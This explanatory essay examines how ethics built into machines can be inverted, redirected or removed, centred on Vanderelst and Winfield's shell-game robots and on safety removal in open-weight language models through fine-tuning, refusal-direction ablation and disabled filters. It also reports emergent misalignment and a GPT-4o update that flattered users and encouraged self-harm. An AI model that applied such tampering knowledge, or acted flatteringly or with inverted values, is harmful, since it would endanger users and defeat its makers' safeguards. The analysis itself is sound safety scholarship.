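# How easily built-in ethics in AI can be inverted for harm

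## What does it mean to build ethics into a machine, and to invert it?

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. It covers laboratory robots that warn a person away from a bad choice and, in a broader sense, chatbots that decline to explain how to make a poison. Such systems need some way of telling better outcomes from worse ones. People in the field have worried for years that a machine could use this ability just as well to pick out the worse outcomes and bring them about. How much someone would have to change to make that happen depends largely on where in the machine the ethics sits. Engineers have put it either in a separate component that scores outcomes or in the numbers that a language model acquires in training.

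### Values in a module of their own

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because it checks that the customer has the money before it pays out, without reasoning about theft. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. This distinction concerns what a machine does and leaves open how it is built. Moor thinks a programmed script may be the best way, and mentions training a neural network as an alternative. The choice of method matters a great deal to someone who wants to tamper with the machine.

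Programming ethics into a machine usually produces an explicit value module, a separate and identifiable part of the system that scores outcomes or actions as good or bad. In a repeating loop, the system lists its possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and uses an evaluation function to turn each predicted outcome into a number for how desirable it is. It then carries out the action with the highest number. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a small humanoid robot with this kind of loop, in which changing one line of the evaluation function turned the robot from a helper into an aggressor.

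Suppose a robot care assistant chooses lunch for the residents of a nursing home, one of whom has a peanut allergy. The kitchen offers vegetable soup, pasta, and noodles in peanut sauce. The robot's evaluation function scores these 5, 2 and −10 for their effect on her, so it brings her the soup. To make this choice, the robot needs more than a rule against harm. It also needs a record of her allergy, the ingredients of each dish and some information about what she likes. Vanderelst and Winfield likewise say that robotic assistants in general need a model of a person's preferences and goals before they can help that person.

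The design is older than today's chatbots and has prominent backers. In *World Models*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) describes a system in which a world model predicts the consequences of imagined actions. A task objective scores how well those actions get the job done, and guardrail objectives score whether they stay within safety limits. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots that plan this way, lists "trajectory-ranking integrity" among its security goals, meaning that a dangerous imagined future should not rank above a safe one. Inverting the value module would break that property.

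Machine ethicists call an approach top-down when the scoring rule comes from a moral theory, and bottom-up when the machine learns ethical behaviour from data. In hybrid approaches, the machine learns how much good each outcome does, then applies a fixed rule to what it has learned. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because programmers have long experience checking symbolic rules. Unfortunately, rules that are readable enough to inspect can also be found and rewritten by a saboteur.

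### Values spread through a language model

A large language model has no such part. It is a neural network made of simple connected processing units, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually to reduce the network's mistakes. A finished model is essentially a very large file of these weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and they change with every word. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Persona vectors* (2025) that AI models represent abstract concepts as patterns of activations. Researchers can therefore sometimes locate a concept inside a running model even though no programmer put it there.

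The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces "George W. Bush", then continues with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. The model is continuing a document, which is all that pre-training taught it to do.

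*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a base model does, in a way, have values. Authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model that predicts their text learns their norms along with their facts. It never scores possible continuations with an explicit utility function. It seems right that the model picks up knowledge and values together, but the argument relies on the well-behaved majority of authors, and the text also includes villains in novels and trolls on web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the model to an author who can write a vast range of characters, and that range includes unpleasant ones.

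Developers therefore train the base model further, to act as a helpful assistant and to decline harmful requests. This is safety training, one part of post-training. A well-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Lambert describes it, developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers according to those preferences. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

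The reward model is much like the care assistant's evaluation function, but the robot runs its evaluation function before every action, while the reward model is used only during training. Its scores shape billions of weights, producing a learned safety feature. This is a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, that training has spread through the weights without anyone writing a module for it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says that developers do not program AI assistants like normal software but "grow" them.

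Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. People mostly do it for ordinary purposes, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, because it adjusts the same weights. Whether an outsider can try this depends on who holds the weights. The maker of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and users send in text, while the maker of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy.

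Companies also surround their models with filters that block harmful requests or answers. Like a value module, a filter is easy to find because it is separate from the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable such filters. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on what training has put into its weights.

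### Inversion, redirection and removal

Repurposing is any change that makes a system built to behave ethically serve harmful ends. The care assistant can be repurposed by inversion, redirection or removal, and each affects the resident's lunch differently.

Inversion makes a system seek what its values rate as bad. Putting a minus sign in front of the resident's score lowers the soup to −5 and the pasta to −2, and raises the peanut noodles to 10. The assistant then brings her the noodles, using the allergy record that used to protect her to choose a meal that will hurt her.

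Redirection keeps the same decision procedure but changes whose interests count. Suppose the assistant ignores her allergy and scores each lunch by what the nursing home earns on it: 1 for the soup, 4 for the pasta and 3 for the noodles. It picks the pasta, which does her no harm. Then a supplier discount raises the noodles to 5, and the assistant picks the noodles despite her allergy.

Removing the ethics deletes a safeguard, so the assistant stops checking lunches against her record and brings whatever anyone orders. On most days the order is harmless, but a careless visitor might order noodles for her, and a malicious one might ask which dish contains peanuts and get a prompt, accurate answer.

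Only the inverted assistant has harm as its own goal. A redirected assistant might also hurt her systematically if the home stood to inherit her money, but it would do so to get the money, and would stop once the harm no longer helped it get the money. The inverted assistant has no such reason to stop, and it would harm her without anyone asking it to.

A system with a value module aims, in an exact sense, at whatever its evaluation function scores highest. With language models, "aims at" is a looser phrase. Marks and colleagues warn that it may be a mistake to attribute goals or values to the network, and instead attribute them to the assistant character that the network plays. A workable test of whether a language model aims at harm is whether it behaves harmfully across many situations in which nobody asked it to. A model that has only lost its refusals does not meet this test, since it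 helps as readily with harmless requests as with harmful ones. Emergent misalignment, broad malicious behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad conduct, comes much closer to meeting it.

### What counts as easy

A change can be easy in one respect and hard in another, so it helps to consider separately how much access, knowledge and effort it requires, and how competent the system remains afterward.

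Access means the parts of a system a person must be able to reach to invert its ethics. Bengio and colleagues rank levels of access to language models. At the lowest level, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. At higher levels, they can use it through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or fine-tune it through the company's service. Above those, they can download the weights, and at the highest level they can use the weights, data and code without restrictions. For a robot with a value module, the equivalent is permission to edit its code.

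Access also determines whether anyone can reverse the damage. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. People download that model over three million times a month, and nobody can recall the copies.

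Inverting a system's ethics by reversing a sign takes little skill beyond knowing where the sign is, while retraining a network takes more. But one skilled person can do the work for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and the next user only has to download one.

Effort means time, data and computing power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives two levels of effort for language models, a few steps of fine-tuning and work comparable to full retraining. The gap is enormous, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Improving tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or activations, largely means making attacks take more effort.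 Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work sufficiently laborious.

The harm an inverted model can do also depends on how much competence it keeps. An inverted care assistant, for example, is less able to poison someone if it has lost the allergy record. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a test suite for tampering with language models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. In their main comparison, they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, a model can look dangerous because it refuses nothing, even if it is too damaged to give a wrongdoer any practical help.

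### Malice and accident

A machine's built-in ethics can be inverted without malicious intent. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone sets out to cause harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A programmer who loads the allergy list into the field for favourite foods by mistake has inverted the care assistant. Moor gives a similar example of an imaginary program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It works well until 2000, and then puts new dates before old ones.

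Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious from accidental tampering with language models by intent. Malicious tampering is an attempt to induce harmful or unrestricted behaviour. Accidental tampering happens when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. The developer already has the necessary access and knowledge, so neither is a barrier to accidents. The risk depends instead on how small a mistake is enough to cause one and how soon somebody notices.

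Researchers have studied such changes at several points where values enter a system. One is the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusal.

| Case | What changes | Repurposing that may result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot evaluation function | The line of code that turns a predicted outcome into a score | Redirection or inversion |
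| Written rules | The text that tells a system which conduct is good or bad | Inversion, redirection or removal |
| Reward sign | The plus or minus in front of the reward during training | Inversion |
| Refusal | The model's activity along the refusal direction | Removal |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on new examples | Removal, or something close to inversion in emergent misalignment |

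## How did one changed line turn an ethical robot into an aggressive one?

In 2014 a radio interviewer asked the roboticist Alan Winfield whether someone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. He said yes, but he did not realise how easy it would be until his colleague Dieter Vanderelst designed an experiment to do it. Vanderelst and Winfield posted a preprint in 2016 and presented a peer-reviewed version at a conference in February 2018.

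The experiment imitates a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which one. The player has a robot helper that can see through the cups. For the laboratory version, Vanderelst and Winfield used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. A red one stood in for the human player, and a blue one was the helper. Two circles on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button counted as a win and the wrong button as a loss. At the start of each trial, the experimenters told the helper which button was correct, then sent the red robot toward one of the buttons without that information.

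### How the helper chose what to do

The helper's ethics came from a component called the Ethical Layer. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, add this layer to an ordinary robot controller, which turns long-term goals into tasks and tasks into movements. The layer checks a behaviour before the robot carries it out. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that a designer could spread the same functions throughout the controller, and they think human brains probably work that way. They chose a separate layer because engineers can inspect and verify it independently.

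In the 2017 tests, a Nao with such a layer followed a ranked set of rules based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It walked to a dangerous spot when the stand-in ordered it to. When the stand-in was walking into danger, the Nao disregarded its orders and blocked the way.

In the shell game, the layer ran about once a second, each time starting from the same five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.

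It then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed the stand-in was heading for the button closest to its direction of movement, and it extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed both robots would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance. If the action was to point, it assumed the stand-in would walk to the button the helper pointed at instead of its own goal.

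Next, the layer gave each robot a score between 0 and 1 for its predicted final position:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button, 0.50 at 0.25 m and 0.92 at 0.5 m, then levels off just below 1. The constant 0.25 is the distance at which the score reaches one half, and the 10 controls how steeply it rises there. Vanderelst and Winfield had used the same curve in 2017, with d as the distance from a dangerous place. They chose both constants arbitrarily and report that other values give qualitatively similar results.

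The formula doesn't quite suit a betting game, because it gives a high score for keeping away from the wrong button even if the robot never reaches the correct one. A player who stops half a metre from the wrong button and presses nothing still gets 0.92.

Finally, the layer combined the two robots' scores into one total for each action. This is the line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed between experiments:

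- For the ethical robot, the total is the stand-in's score.
- For the competitive robot, the total is the helper's own score.
- For the aggressive robot, the total is the stand-in's score with a minus sign in front.

The helper carried out the action with the highest total, as long as the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2. The 2017 version also used a 0.2 margin, to stop the robot from switching between actions over trivial differences. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) describes an earlier robot that could change its decision every half second. When two stand-ins headed for danger at once, it often dithered, and in one run it saved neither.

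### A worked example

The distances in this illustration are invented. The buttons are 1 m apart, and the helper stands 0.6 m from each, close enough to reach either one before the stand-in, which has just set off from the opposite side. A robot that finishes on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that finishes on the correct button scores about 1.00. A helper that stays where it is scores 0.97.

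| Helper's action | Stand-in's score if it was heading for the correct button | Helper's score in that case | Stand-in's score if it was heading for the wrong button | Helper's score in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Walk to the correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
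| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The 0.92 comes from blocking: the helper gets to the wrong button first, and the stand-in stops half a metre short of it.

Under the ethical rule, only the stand-in's scores matter. If the stand-in is heading for the wrong button, pointing to the correct one scores highest, at 1.00, compared with 0.92 for blocking. If the stand-in is already heading for the correct button, four of the five actions score 1.00, so the helper gains nothing by interfering.

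The competitive rule counts only the helper's own score. Walking to the correct button scores highest wherever the stand-in is going, but only by 1.00 to 0.97 over standing still, because a helper that stands still is also a safe distance from the wrong button.

The minus sign in the aggressive rule reverses the stand-in's scores. When the stand-in is heading for the correct button, four actions now score −1.00, so pointing to the wrong button scores highest, at −0.08. When the stand-in is already heading for the wrong button, the two actions that would save it now score −0.92 and −1.00, while the other three, including doing nothing, tie at −0.08.

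Vanderelst and Winfield do not say how the helper breaks ties, and their margin of 0.2 between the highest and lowest totals does not explain it. The helper always has one action that would send the stand-in to the correct button and another that would send it to the wrong one, so under the ethical and aggressive rules these totals are always 0.92 apart. In the 2017 version, the best action had to beat the second best by 0.2. That would explain why the helper stands still in a tie, but in this example it would also stop the ethical helper from pointing when it should, since pointing beats blocking by only 0.08. The published rules therefore explain every choice the robots made between a good action and a bad one, but do not fully explain why they did nothing when several actions were equally good.

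### What the robots did

With the ethical rule in place, the helper stayed still while the stand-in walked to the correct button. When the stand-in set off for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms to point to the correct one, and the stand-in changed course and won.

The competitive helper went to the correct button every time. If the stand-in was also heading there, the helper blocked it. Otherwise, the helper let the stand-in walk to the wrong button and lose. This is redirection, with the helper's own score in place of the stand-in's. The evaluation function recorded little harm to a blocked stand-in because it ended up well away from the wrong button, and the function could not account for the win the helper had taken from it.

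The aggressive helper did the opposite of the ethical one. When the stand-in headed for the correct button, the helper pointed to the wrong one, and the stand-in turned around and lost. When the stand-in was already heading for the wrong button, the helper did nothing. It never went to the correct button itself, although in the example above it could have done so without losing anything. It also gained nothing from the stand-in's losses.

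Only one line changed, so the aggressive helper predicted the stand-in's movements as well as the ethical helper had. In the conference version, Vanderelst and Winfield call the ease of the change "hardly surprising", because both kinds of behaviour need the same machinery. But the result changed Winfield's mind. He still favoured building ethical robots in 2016, but had serious doubts by 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

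### How much the demonstration proves

The "human" was a robot running a script. It walked to its assigned button unless the helper blocked it, and it always went where the helper pointed. The helper predicted the robot's moves by assuming it would behave this way, so the experimenters had in effect written both the person's behavior and the helper's model of it. A real person who lost a few rounds this way would stop trusting the helper, and with only two buttons they could start winning by doing the opposite of what it suggested. To keep doing harm, an aggressive helper would need a model of the player that included distrust, so that it could give good advice often enough to stay believable. The experiment did not test a helper like that.

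The robots also had the help of four overhead cameras, which tracked both of them 30 times a second, and a desktop computer, which controlled them over Wi-Fi. The helper never had to recognise a person, work out what that person wanted or judge which outcome would be bad for them, because the experimenters supplied all of that.

The paper shows three runs for each of the six combinations of robot and starting direction, without any statistics. This seems a minor weakness, because the stand-in was scripted and the helper followed a formula, so more runs would mostly have measured how reliably Nao robots walk. The experiment is more a working demonstration than a test of a hypothesis that could easily have failed.

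More importantly, the helper judged good and bad entirely by one number. Readers raised this in comments on Winfield's blog post about his experiment with Vanderelst. One doubted that anybody would build ethics this way and proposed several separate checks, including a processor wired directly to the motors that would stop any movement it predicted would hurt someone. Reversing one score would then leave the other checks working. Another reader, Marius Stücheli, suggested using the same evaluation to judge both whether an action is ethical and whether it is effective. Inverting that evaluation would produce a robot that aimed at harm but chose ineffective ways to cause it. The idea is ingenious, but nobody in the discussion built it, and a saboteur who understood the design could presumably reverse only the ethical judgment.

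Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the software themselves, so they knew which line to change and had permission to change it. A thief with a finished robot might have to work from compiled code, which is much harder to read, and Stücheli wondered whether the change would still be so easy. The one-line change therefore shows how little effort an insider needs. That is still worrying for a manufacturer's customers, because the manufacturer is an insider with the same access.

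### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the shell-game experiment, either with other robots or with human players. The preprint would have been little help in doing so because it has a row of X's where the address of the code and data should be, although the code for the 2017 experiments is public. There has also been little practical demand, since according to Winfield no ethical robots were in use outside research as of July 2025. But researchers have developed related designs in which a robot's regard for others depends on a few adjustable numbers.

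*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) puts the ethical, selfish and hostile cases on one continuous scale. In its two-agent model, each agent's total reward is its own reward plus λ times the other's. With λ at 1, an agent values both rewards equally. At 0 it is purely selfish, and at −1 it values the other's loss as much as its own gain. The three robots in the shell game are more extreme, because each counts only one party's score. But λ can vary continuously between kindness and hostility, so a robot could become slightly hostile as easily as very hostile.

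Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to infer an agent's λ from its behaviour in simulated games, including a version of the cooking game Overcooked with antisocial chefs. This is hard because an agent might obstruct a partner out of spite or because its own goals happen to conflict with the partner's. They found that if a method does not separate an agent's own preferences from its attitude to others, an attempt to produce altruistic behaviour can produce hostile behaviour instead, even if no one changes the sign. For example, an assistant that mistook a chef's spite for an ordinary preference might help that chef ruin the others' meals.

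In an experiment from Sakamoto and Takeuchi's *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), real people wore headsets and walked on a treadmill between poles, passing a virtual robot that was trying to hand out objects. One number, ψ, set how quickly the robot adjusted its own desire for contact to the desire it estimated in the participant. At a low setting, the robot kept approaching people who were trying to get past and hindered them, while at a higher setting it did not. According to the paper, a negative ψ gives the opposite of consideration. Sakamoto and Takeuchi used negative values only in simulation, for an imaginary participant rejecting the robot, so no real participant encountered the nearest equivalent of the aggressive helper. The paper also seems to contain an accidental sign reversal, which is an easy mistake to make. Taken literally, a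 minus sign in the printed equations would make a positive ψ widen the gap between the robot's desires and the person's. This is presumably a misprint, since the text and the results treat positive values as considerate.

In other designs, the important numbers come from users rather than the code. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot in a shopping mall. The robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Both have used an app to rank, from 1 to 5, how much precedence various needs deserve. The robot adds up the ranks of the needs that apply to each request. By Alice's ranking, her request gets 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's gets 2. By Bob's ranking, Alice's request gets 5 + 3 = 8 and his own gets 4, so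 the robot stays with Alice.

Bob could try to redirect this robot without any programming. If he ranked old age at 5 and everything else at 1, his profile would favour him by 5 to 2. Alice's would still favour her, and when the two profiles conflict, the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served. No profile could invert the robot's ethics, because every rank is positive and each additional need raises a request's score. To make a need count against the person who has it, someone would have to change the code that adds up the ranks.

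Another line of work gives the ethical component a smaller role. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces it to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" to keep lethal military robots within the laws of war. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated robot arm. A small language model processes a written description of a task, and the governor converts the model's output into a risk score. The arm does the task if the score is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

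Reversing that comparison would make the arm carry out tasks it rated as dangerous and refuse harmless ones. Someone else would still have to propose the dangerous task, because this kind of governor can only allow or block actions. The Ethical Layer, by contrast, compares several actions and enforces the one with the highest total, so reversing the score makes it look for the most harmful action it can find. The simpler design limits what a saboteur can do by changing one line, but it does not make the arm safe. Even without tampering, the governor's language model labelled 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions in its validation data, about a third, as acceptable.

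## Does the ability to help people always contain the ability to harm them?

The shell-game helper needed only one changed line because the rest of its software was as useful for harming the player as for helping. Vanderelst and Winfield think this will be true of ethical robots in general. The AI that makes a robot ethical, they write, "can always be exploited to make unethical robots". This is a dual-use argument, a claim that a technology built for good purposes serves bad ones too. It has four steps:

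1. To act ethically, a machine has to predict what its actions will do to people and know what those people want.
2. That knowledge is useful for any aim, including harming them.
3. Only a small, separate part of the machine makes it use the knowledge ethically, and someone can change that part.
4. So anyone who builds an ethical machine has nearly built an unethical one.

An experiment with two small robots cannot establish a claim about every ethical machine. The argument applies much better to a care assistant that knows a resident's allergies than to a cash machine.

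### How much an ethical machine has to know

Many machines behave acceptably while knowing almost nothing about anyone. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an automated factory that must shut down when a person walks onto the production floor. Detecting the person may be difficult, but the ethical problem is trivial because the designers have already decided what should happen. The system can therefore work without knowing anything about what people want.

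Cave and colleagues think ethical reasoning becomes important when the possible situations are too varied to list and nobody can write a complete rule in advance. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, describe such a case, in which an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to their paper from machine ethicists and commentators. Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, just as a mechanical grabber would pick it up. A robot that the person has accepted as a guardian of their health should probably refuse, unless the person is dying and comfort matters more than health. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson add that the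 person's doctor may have left instructions, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or could interact with medication. A robot that handled the request well would therefore have detailed information about the person's illness, mood and medication, which would also help someone who wanted to hurt that person.

Fixed prohibitions seem to require much less understanding of people. By 2009, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech had built a prototype of his ethical governor for a simulated military drone. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It holds a list of prohibitions, such as the laws of war's ban on attacking hospitals, and a list of obligations from the rules for a particular mission. An attack can go ahead only if it breaks no active prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. In one test,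 the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. To do this, the governor needed a map and a rule, but no model of what the mourners wanted.

If someone deleted this veto, the drone would attack the funeral, since in the test the underlying software proposed attacks on every enemy target it identified. The drone would then be as dangerous as that software already was without the veto. If someone reversed the veto instead, the drone would attack soldiers in cemeteries and spare them in open country. It still would not seek out civilians, because the governor, like the one in the simulated robot arm, could not propose actions.

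But Arkin's governor also chooses how to carry out the attacks its rules permit. It compares weapons and firing positions, estimates the deaths and damage from each, and looks for the least collateral damage. In another test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still have died. A small evaluation function makes this choice. Reversing it would make the drone choose whichever permitted attack killed the most bystanders, using the same estimates that had protected them. The ban on hitting the hospital would still hold unless someone changed that as well.

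A machine can therefore stay within ethical limits while knowing little about people, so an attacker gains little by corrupting it. If its designers also want it to minimise harm, it has to estimate harm, and an attacker can use the same estimate to maximise harm. Care work gives designers a reason to build machines that estimate harm, because a list of forbidden acts would settle few cases like the fourth glass of wine. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

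### Whether knowledge about people serves any aim

Vanderelst and Winfield point out that to hurt someone effectively, people need to know that person's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. They expect ethical robots to need a basic understanding of these too. Some of this knowledge is more dangerous than the rest. An attacker could use a resident's allergy record to kill her, but could use her preference for soup over pasta only for petty cruelty.

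One objection is that what someone learns about a person depends on their attitude to that person. A nurse who cares about a patient may notice small changes that an indifferent nurse would miss, and patients confide in people they trust. Perhaps a hostile machine would never learn enough about people to be very good at harming them.

Human manipulators are a reason to doubt that understanding people requires caring about them. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which means being moved by it. A con artist needs cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would get in the way. A torturer can use a prisoner's fears without sharing the distress, and people with psychopathic traits can read others' feelings while being little moved by them. These cases show that adults can understand people without caring about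 them, but not that someone could acquire that understanding without ever having cared about anyone. They also provide little evidence about how a machine would learn.

Proposals for ethical machines deliberately separate understanding from concern. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons write that ethical robots must recognise people's feelings and deal with them properly, but should have no emotions themselves, because emotions lead people to behave badly. Sharing another person's pain may hold some people back from cruelty. A robot built to the Andersons' specification would lack this restraint, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on its principles.

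In the same paper, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas would also let care robots imitate feelings. He does not consider this deceptive if the robot genuinely follows ethical principles, and he contrasts it with people who fake friendliness to hide an intention to harm. If those principles were inverted, the robot would seem as friendly as before while aiming to harm, like the people he describes.

The objection works better against a machine that is hostile from the start, because people would avoid it and tell it less. Someone who inverts a finished machine gets everything it learned while it was helpful. The inverted care assistant would already have the resident's trust. Its knowledge would go out of date as her health changed and she became wary, but it might need only one lunch to harm her.

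### Whether the ethics is a small part that someone can change

In the 2019 paper, Winfield says that a few lines of code expressed his robot's ethical rules, and that this code became "a single point of vulnerability". Other designs have no such point. Rosas describes a healthcare robot that follows instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers use ethical principles to write the instructions, but the principles themselves are not in the program, which makes the robot an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. The program has no sign to reverse, so an attacker who wanted the robot to do harm in every situation would have to rewrite the instructions one at a time and think of a harmful replacement for each.

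Spreading the values out in this way does not protect against false information. Cave and colleagues note that even the best reasoner reaches false conclusions from false premises, and they mention a machine that fails to detect the people it ought to protect. If someone altered a patient's record, Rosas's robot would follow its good instructions and give the wrong medicine.

An attacker could still change the ethics of a machine that learns them from examples, even though nobody writes the rules by hand. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe research in which a machine derives an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and uses it to guide its actions. Their later robot for elderly care weighs duties that include respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and keeping its own battery charged. The Andersons insist that the robot's designers should be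 able to produce the principle to justify its behaviour, because they think the public will trust only a transparent machine. But they also say the principle drives everything the machine does, so changing it would change all of the machine's behaviour. An attacker could also tamper with the examples. Cave and colleagues warn that a robot may infer unacceptable principles from flawed examples even when nobody means any harm.

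Another possibility, suggested by one of Winfield's readers, is to make an attacker defeat several separate checks. Adam Poulsen would let a robot make ethical decisions only within limits set by safety. He imagines an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, out of respect for their independence, but takes back control if they are about to hit something. If someone inverted the ethical part, the chair might refuse control to the people who most valued it, but it would still stop before a collision unless the attacker also disabled the safety system. The design of Arkin's governor similarly called for special "two-key" permission to change the stored laws of war.

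The claim that ethics is a small, changeable part is therefore true of some designs and false of others. Avoiding this weakness makes the values harder to check or correct, because nobody can find them. Language models have this problem with their learned safety features, and we need experiments to learn whether values spread through billions of weights are hard to change.

### What the ethics adds for someone who wants to do harm

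A malicious builder could start from almost any capable machine, and many simple ones, instead of an ethical robot. Neely points out that a person can drop a heavy object out of a window onto someone's head, yet nobody tries to make all objects light. Cave and colleagues similarly concede that many machines without ethical reasoning are also open to error and corruption, and that adding it might make some of them more resilient. The dual-use argument matters only if adding ethics makes harm easier.

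Winfield believes it does. In Robohub, he imagines hackers changing the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turning them into weapons. He accepts that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but thinks those cars are far harder to weaponise. He believes robots with explicit ethics are "uniquely vulnerable" because their behaviour depends on a small number of rules.

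Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment did not test this comparison, because nobody tried to subvert a robot that had no ethical layer. The claim is also doubtful for cars. A driverless car with no explicit ethics still has to detect pedestrians and plan a path around them. If its planner penalises each possible path for likely collisions, that penalty is an evaluation function whether or not the manufacturer calls it ethics. Reversing the penalty would produce the weapon Winfield fears. The danger seems to come from making behaviour depend on one central score, and engineers have ordinary reasons to do that in machines that nobody calls ethical.

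Ethical abilities add more to a machine's capacity for harm when the harm depends on persuading somebody. Cave and colleagues worry that people could use a machine's convincing ethical explanations to make others accept serious wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the word "moral" already encourages users to believe that a robot may care about them. An adviser with inverted ethics could therefore give a plausible justification for bad advice to a listener inclined to believe it.

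So whether the last step of the argument holds depends on the kind of harm. Ethics adds little to a machine's ability to run people over if it can already see and move. But if the harm is tailored to one person or needs the victim's cooperation, the developers of an ethical machine have already built much of what an attacker would need.

### Why Winfield changed his mind

In an August 2016 blog post about the Vanderelst and Winfield experiment, Winfield still wanted people to build ethical robots. He thought the benefits far outweighed the risks and that there might be no choice for driverless cars. He proposed making a robot's ethics impossible to hack by having the robot contact a secure server, which would issue a "cryptographic ethics ticket" to switch on its ethical functions. He and Vanderelst were less confident in their preprint, where they warned that such checks would be unlikely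 to deter determined designers or hackers.

By February 2018 he was weighing three risks. A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour to exploit its own customers, and he cited Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a precedent. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, by mistake or deliberately, so he thought it best for robots to have no adjustable ethics settings. But fixed settings would not stop hackers, whom he considered the most serious risk. Encryption and authentication would not stop those willing to steal the keys. He now had "very serious doubts" about embedding ethical decisions in safety-critical robots. The experiment was the same one he had described in 2016, but he had lost confidence that anyone could keep attackers out.

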